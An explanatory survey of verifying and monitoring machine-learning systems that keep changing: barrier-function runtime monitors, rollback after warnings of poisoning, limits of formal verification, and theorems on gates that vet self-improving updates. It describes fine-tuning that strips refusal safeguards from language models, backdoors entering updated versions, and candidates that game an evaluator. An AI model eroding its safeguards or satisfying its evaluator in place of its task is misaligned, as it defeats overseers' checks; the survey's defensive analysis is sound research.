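A simple formula gives the car's stopping distance. For more complicated machines, engineers may train a neural network to mark out the safe states. This network is a *barrier function* B, which assigns a number to each state x of the machine. It proves safety if it meets these conditions:

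- B(x) ≥ 0 in every starting state.
- B(x) < 0 in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B(x) ≥ 0, the motion satisfies dB/dt + α(B(x)) ≥ 0, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

On the boundary, where B is zero, the last condition prevents B from falling. The machine therefore can't cross into the region where B is negative, which contains all the unsafe states.

A trained network may not meet these conditions everywhere, and checking every state can take too long. Henzinger and colleagues simulated one satellite approaching another, using six numbers to describe its relative position and velocity. Verifying the barrier function took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of eight units and 253 seconds for one with four layers of eight units. For a network with eight layers of 16 units, the verifier had not finished after two hours.

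Their monitor checks only the states that the satellite could reach soon:

1. Use the current state and the limits on thrust to calculate a region that contains every state reachable within a chosen time.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state, continue.
3. Otherwise, search between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where B is zero. Around that point the ReLU network is linear, so the monitor can check the conditions exactly.
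4. Check the neighbouring linear pieces that lie on the boundary and inside the region. If any check fails, switch to a fail-safe mode or a backup controller.

The checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when the monitor looked 20 seconds ahead, compared with the 100 milliseconds between the satellite controller's actions. For the network that the verifier could not finish checking, the monitor found violations on 5 of 323 simulated flights when it looked four seconds ahead, and on 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. An incorrect certificate can therefore still be good enough for the next few seconds of a flight.

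The guarantee requires every check to finish before the next observation, so a low average time is not enough. Checks take longest near the boundary, where they may have to examine many linear pieces. The fail-safe may also act too late if the satellite is already about to leave the safe region. The calculation of reachable states relies on a correct model of the satellite's motion.

The monitor doesn't need the controller's parameters, which makes it promising for a controller that keeps learning, but Henzinger and colleagues tested it only on trained networks that no longer changed. Their formal definition also refers to the commands of one particular controller. To cover updates to the controller, the check would have to hold for every command within the thrust limits.

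### What to do after a warning

After a warning, the owners can stop further learning, switch to a backup, retrain the model or restore a stored copy of an earlier version (*roll back*). Before rolling back, they have to choose a version. If the system updates after every case and the test takes 23 cases to give a warning, at least 23 versions are suspect. In a test that tops up the capital to 1, the last top-up gives a rough estimate of when the errors increased. Poisoning may have started much earlier, so a version that performed well may already contain a backdoor.

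Restoring version A of the alarm also restores the proof of the owners' rule, but version A's old error rate and calibration may not return, because the data may have changed. Suppose incidents now tend to produce readings near (0.3, 0.7), while readings near (0.7, 0.3) have become harmless. Version A gets both wrong, so restoring it would undo the corrections that this drift made necessary.

When image corruption gradually increased in Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, the original model made more errors than the adapted one, so rolling back would have made matters worse. In the experiment where adaptation collapsed, the corruption was mild and the original model would probably have done better. The owners can check whether rolling back would help by running the old version in the background on the same labelled cases, with a separate bet against each version. If both versions fail,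 they need a backup or a new model.

The response also has to be safe when the warning is false. In Han and Qu's system, each warning made the model learn faster and reset part of its internal state. During a brief period of large errors in weather data, warnings kept triggering this response. With one forecasting model, the error at the worst step rose to 12 times its level without the monitor. With the other two, every run failed completely. Most of the protection came from a simpler component that limited the influence of unusual observations and needed no statistical guarantee. Han and Qu conclude that existing methods lack a response that does only limited harm when a warning is wrong. Braking unnecessarily usually does limited harm, but rolling back unnecessarily discards useful learning unless the owners keep the newer version.

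The monitor may need to change along with the model. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest recalibrating monitors at regular intervals if the system keeps learning. After a rollback, the owners also have to restore or recalculate the uncertainty threshold, because one set for the newer version may be wrong for the restored one.

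## Where does formal verification fall short, and which limits are fundamental?

Some limits on formal verification come from today's tools, and better engineering may remove them. Others are theorems that apply to every possible tool, so the owners of an adaptive learner have to design around them.

### What researchers have verified so far

*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 that applied formal methods to machine learning. Eleven concern neural networks that control machines, and many of the others cover image recognition or agents that learn by trial and error. The networks were small or medium-sized, and nearly all the studies applied formal methods only after training.

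Only one study, by Guissouma and colleagues, clearly deals with models that change after deployment. A carmaker retrains a model on new driving data and sends several candidates to the vehicle, where they run in the background. A monitor checks all of them against formal safety rules, and a candidate replaces the active model if it does better. Like other runtime checks, this monitoring proves nothing about situations that have not yet occurred.

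Research on adaptive systems is slightly more common than one study in 46. Newcomb and Ochoa searched for terms such as "safety-critical", and their 46 studies include neither IVAN nor Wei and Liu's verifier for a network that updates at every step.

Ladner and colleagues report that the latest verification competition had 3,618 problems across both tracks, on 553 networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The upper figure is less impressive than it looks because it belongs to an image classifier from a 2022 benchmark with only 18 problems, some of which let just a single pixel change. The benchmark for transformers, the design behind language models, has two image classifiers, each with two or three layers and fewer than 77,000 parameters. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

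Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, 2025). Reusing proofs typically makes verification a few times faster, which barely helps with models of that size. The National Academies concluded that existing methods cannot feasibly be scaled to give meaningful safety guarantees for such models. However, the tools may improve quickly. Two researchers used an AI coding assistant to build the competition's second-placed verifier in two months.

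### Requirements that are hard to write down

Formal verification needs a specification, however fast the verifier is. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US workshop, notes that properties concerning meaning typically have no mathematical formula. Safety also depends on context. A robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

Systems that generate text or images are particularly hard to verify because their output, such as a summary, can be good or bad in many ways, while a classifier's label is either right or wrong. Dolcetti and colleagues suggest checking generated content for plagiarism, which would first require a formal definition of plagiarism.

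One of the competition's benchmarks shows how much a formal version of a requirement can leave out. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human, so a chatbot needs to recognise when someone asks whether it is human. The benchmark's designers collected such questions, generated paraphrases of each, and used a language model to turn every sentence into 30 numbers. For each question, they drew the smallest box containing all its paraphrases. The verifier has to prove that a small network labels every point in the box correctly.

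A proof would cover every point in the box, including points that match no sentence. It might not cover a paraphrase that nobody generated, because the numbers representing that paraphrase could lie outside the box. It also would not cover the language model that produced the numbers, or the chatbot's answer once it has recognised the question.

Specifications can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose the owners of the two-sensor alarm decide that it must sound whenever x₁ ≥ 0.7, instead of x₁ ≥ 0.8. Version A scores −0.1 at (0.7, 0), so it breaks the new rule. The old proof is still correct, but it covers only the old rule.

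Drift causes a related problem, because a specification may describe the wrong kinds of change. Most proofs about images allow small changes to each pixel, but the National Academies point out that these often don't match real changes such as different weather. One promising approach trains a second network to imitate a type of change, then proves that the classifier works on everything the second network can produce. The competition includes a benchmark of this kind, which slants handwritten digits. Such a proof covers only the changes the second network has learned, so other changes can still cause failures.

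### Depth, hard problems and rounding

Bounds get looser with depth because each layer's calculation uses the worst case for the layers before it. If a small change can double at every layer in this calculation, it can grow by a factor of about a thousand over ten layers and about a billion over thirty. The change in the real network may never come close to that size. Splitting the problem into cases tightens the bounds, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of successive splits.

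Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this often reduces accuracy. One competition benchmark comes from six image classifiers trained this way. The two that had to withstand the largest changes classified only about 57% of ordinary photographs correctly. Across all six, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each.

Some verification problems would probably remain slow even with perfect engineering. Another benchmark turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle asks whether its variables can be set to 0 or 1 so that every clause, such as "a or b or c", is true. ReLU units can express both requirements. For x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at the endpoints, so requiring it to be zero forces x to be 0 or 1. With the variables restricted to these values, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 exactly when at least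 one of a, b and c is 1.

A complete verifier that was always fast could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This limit applies to the worst case, so networks that do useful work may be much easier to verify. Undetectable backdoors set a similar limit, which also depends on an unproved assumption.

Proofs also usually treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. Ladner and colleagues created a separate category for counterexamples that fit the problem only within a tolerance of 0.0001, because different software can compute slightly different outputs from the same network. Version A's margin of 0.1 is large enough to absorb rounding errors, but a margin of a billionth might not be. An update can shrink the margin even if the system still meets the specification in exact arithmetic.

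### Safeguards that fine-tuning erodes

Language-model developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can weaken this safeguard in later versions. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and it then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards of the models they tested, though less severely.

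In a 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues traced much of this fragility to safety training that mainly changed the first few words of an answer. A model that starts with a refusal tends to continue refusing, but fine-tuning can easily change those first words. Limiting how far fine-tuning could alter them made the safeguards last longer.

Nobody can currently prove that a fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests, because "harmful" has no formal definition and the models are far too large for existing verifiers. Owners can retest refusals after every update, or treat them as behaviour that an update must not change and measure leakage. Both methods test only a sample of requests, so an attacker may find a harmful request outside the sample that the model fails to refuse.

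### No gate can accept exactly the improvements

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit would remain even if researchers solved all these problems and could state precisely what counts as an improvement. The proof concerns a *gate*, a procedure that compares a proposed update with the current version and must always halt with a decision to accept or reject it.

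They treat each version as a program that scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and scores 0 otherwise. An update is an improvement if the new program scores higher than the current one. A sound gate accepts only improvements, and a complete gate accepts all of them.

The proof that no gate can do both works by contradiction:

1. Suppose such a gate exists.
2. Let the current version p be a program that halts and outputs 0. Its score is 0.
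3. Write a candidate q that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.
4. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0. It is no improvement, so the gate is not sound.
5. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1. It is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

Step 3 requires q to refer to its own code, which Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees is possible. Because the gate always halts, q also halts.

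The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, provided that some programs can score higher than others. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is close to Rice's 1953 theorem that no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that behaves well if rejected and badly if accepted. This is an extreme form of a familiar problem, in which a system learns to satisfy its evaluator instead of performing its task.

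The theorem applies to systems that can run arbitrary programs for an unlimited time, which is a reasonable idealisation of agents that write and execute code. It doesn't apply to every adaptive learner. For a fixed ReLU network, a complete verifier can in principle settle any precise question, so the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

### Searching, flipping coins and hiding the gate

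Moser and colleagues also show that no searcher can always find an improvement in a list of proposals or correctly report that there is none, even though this doesn't require judging every proposal correctly. This holds even if the searcher can read the code that generates the list. Suppose the list starts with a candidate q, followed only by copies of the current program p, which scores 0. The candidate outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if it doesn't. If the searcher picks q, then q is no better than p. If it doesn't, then q was an improvement, and the searcher has either returned a copy of p or wrongly reported that the list contains no improvement.

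The theorem also applies to a gate that flips coins, provided the gate always halts and gives the wrong answer with a probability of at most one third. For any given update, an ordinary program could simulate every possible sequence of coin flips, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept the update if that probability is at least one half. This program would be a perfect gate without randomness, which the theorem rules out.

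Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists. A proposer can also learn to predict the gate's decisions from past ones. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that always halts. Such a gate might do better, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

### Bounded tests and what they miss

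The guarantees hold again if the score counts only what happens within a time limit. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate checks a limited number of proposals. The gate can then run every proposal for T steps and pick one that scores higher than the current version. The trick with q no longer works, because q would have to run the gate to find out its decision. That takes more than T steps, since the gate itself runs q for T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0.

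But this gate is sound and complete only for the bounded score. Moser and colleagues give a chain of updates in which the bounded score rises every time while the true score falls. With six tasks, it looks like this:

| Version | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
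| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task and ruins another. The test can't detect the loss because it already counted the slow answer to that second task as a failure. None of these programs refers to the gate or is designed to deceive it.

Comparing each version with the original doesn't help here, because version 3 also beats version 0 on the test. An occasional longer test would reveal the loss. Nobody yet knows how fast true quality could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

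### Gates that judge updates statistically

Many practical gates predict whether an update is safe by measuring some of its features, without running it. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies how such gates perform over a long series of updates.

At step n, let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe update and tₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens wants the sum of all δₙ to be finite, so that total risk stays bounded, and the sum of all tₙ to be infinite, so that the system never stops accepting updates. The paper often calls accepted updates "improvements", but the definitions require only that they be safe.

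The main assumption is *overlap*: any set of feature values that never occurs among unsafe updates never occurs among safe ones either. Let A be the set of feature values that the gate accepts, and let R(x) be how much likelier the value x is among safe updates than among unsafe ones. Then tₙ is the average, over unsafe updates, of R(x) with values outside A counted as zero. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on averages of products, gives

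tₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β, with β = 1 − 1/α.

Here α is a number above 1, and C depends on α and on how much the safe and unsafe distributions differ. Since β is below 1, tₙ may shrink more slowly than δₙ, but it has to shrink.

Suppose the gate calculates one score per update, and the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for unsafe updates and on 1 for safe ones. With α = 3, the bound is tₙ ≤ 2.72 · δₙ^(2/3). If the owners allow δₙ = 0.01/n², the total risk is about 0.016. The sum of all tₙ is then at most about 0.45, so even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than one on average, however long the system ran.

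The same thing happens under any power-law schedule, in which δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, provided the two distributions are not too different. It need not happen under a slower schedule such as 1/(n ln² n), where the total risk is still finite but the best statistical gate may accept updates indefinitely. Scrivens acknowledges this exception and adds a limit for any fixed number of steps.

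Suppose a system considers a million updates with a total risk of 1, which allows a false acceptance rate of one in a million at each step. In the bell-curve example, the gate must then reject every score below 4.75. A safe update scores above that with probability of about 0.000087, so the gate accepts at most 87 safe updates in a million steps. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a sound verifier.

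The 500,000 comes from assuming that the verifier accepts half of all safe updates. The 87 depends on the distance between the two bell curves. Scrivens reports distances of 0.06 to 0.09 in three physical systems. At those distances, the gate would accept only one or two updates in a million. If better features raised the distance to 5, the gate would accept about 597,000 in a million, more than the verifier.

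### Do the assumptions hold?

Overlap is plausible when a gate uses only a few summary features, since a safe update and an unsafe one can easily look alike. But Scrivens also assumes that an update's parameters determine whether it is safe. A gate that examines all the parameters therefore has enough information to tell safe updates from unsafe ones, so overlap fails.

The verifier in the paper is such a gate. It accepts an update if the parameters are within a set distance of a known safe version. It is therefore a simple classifier, with a proof that no unsafe update lies within that distance. If overlap held for that distance, the theorem would rule out the verifier too. The comparison therefore shows the value of a proved relation between parameters and safety, but doesn't show that classification must fail whatever information the gate uses.

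The theorem also assumes that safe and unsafe updates have the same distributions at every step. Scrivens extends it to changing distributions, as long as the difference between the safe and unsafe distributions stays below a fixed limit. (The appendix requires p > α, but its argument needs p > α/(α − 1).) An adaptive learner might exceed that limit on the difference. If the permitted false acceptance rate fell from one in a million to one in a trillion, a statistical gate could still accept half of the safe updates if the distance between the bell curves grew from 4.75 to 7.03. Scrivens says the million-step limit does not assume fixed distributions, but the calculation uses the same two curves throughout.

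### How far a ball around a safe version reaches

The verifier accepts a ball in parameter space, one of the simplest kinds of safe region. Suppose the safe version has margin m, and moving the parameters by a distance r changes the behaviour by at most L · r, where L is a Lipschitz constant. Then every version closer than m/L to the safe version is also safe.

For the alarm, the quicker argument for reusing version A's proof applies when no parameter has changed by more than 0.033. The ball defined by this limit also excludes some harmless updates. Raising both weights by 0.05 makes the alarm more sensitive, and it still satisfies the owners' rule, but the new version lies outside the ball.

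A ball with a fixed centre can accept updates forever without allowing much progress, since no accepted version can be better than the best one inside it. Scrivens also calculates the acceptance rate for proposals scattered around the original version. An adaptive learner makes proposals around its current version, and once that version is near the edge of the ball, many of them will fall outside. To go further, the owners have to prove a new margin for a new centre.

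For language models, the ball may be tiny. Scrivens estimates that about 12 training steps fit inside it for a two-layer toy network, and about two for a network with the dimensions of Qwen-7B, which has 28 layers. Even these figures may be too high, because the derivation multiplies each layer's effect by the amount by which all later layers could amplify it, but the published radii appear to omit this factor.

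Scrivens also tested the idea on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by changing 147,456 parameters that had been added to it. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, as were 92 of 100 outside it.

The guarantee holds only if L is a true upper limit. Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five, but random directions can easily miss the worst one in a space with 147,456 dimensions. Without a valid L, the 50 safe results show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 6%. Calculating L instead of estimating it made the guarantee unconditional, but only for systems with up to 17,408 parameters.

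Scrivens capped the ball's radius at 2.53, half the length of the starting parameters, although the formula (the margin divided by L) gives about 97. If any of the eight unsafe changes was shorter than 97, the estimate of L is too low for changes of that size. The reported acceptance rate of 35.2% equals 50 of the 142 safe changes tested, so it depends on how many changes Scrivens chose to test inside and outside the ball.

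### What a sound gate has to give up

Moser and colleagues prove that a gate can't be both sound and complete for arbitrary programs. Scrivens's result is consistent with this because it gives up completeness. The ball verifier can keep accepting updates because it is allowed to reject any number of safe ones.

A stronger verifier would still miss some improvements. A gate could accept an update only if the update comes with a formal proof of improvement that the gate can check. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, similarly rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the change helps. Such a gate always halts, and it accepts only real improvements if its proof system is sound.

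Moser and colleagues show that the gate must still miss infinitely many improvements. A computer could gradually list every update that has an acceptable proof by trying all possible proofs. No computer can list all the improvements, because it would have to confirm that the current program scores 0, and a program can score 0 by running forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of provable updates would produce a complete list of improvements, which is impossible.

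The owners can choose which improvements they are willing to lose. They might require proof only for the most important rules and judge general quality with tests, including an occasional longer one. A series of updates could still lower quality between the longer tests, but it could not break a proved rule. The owners would lose updates that obey the rules but come without a proof that the gate can check.
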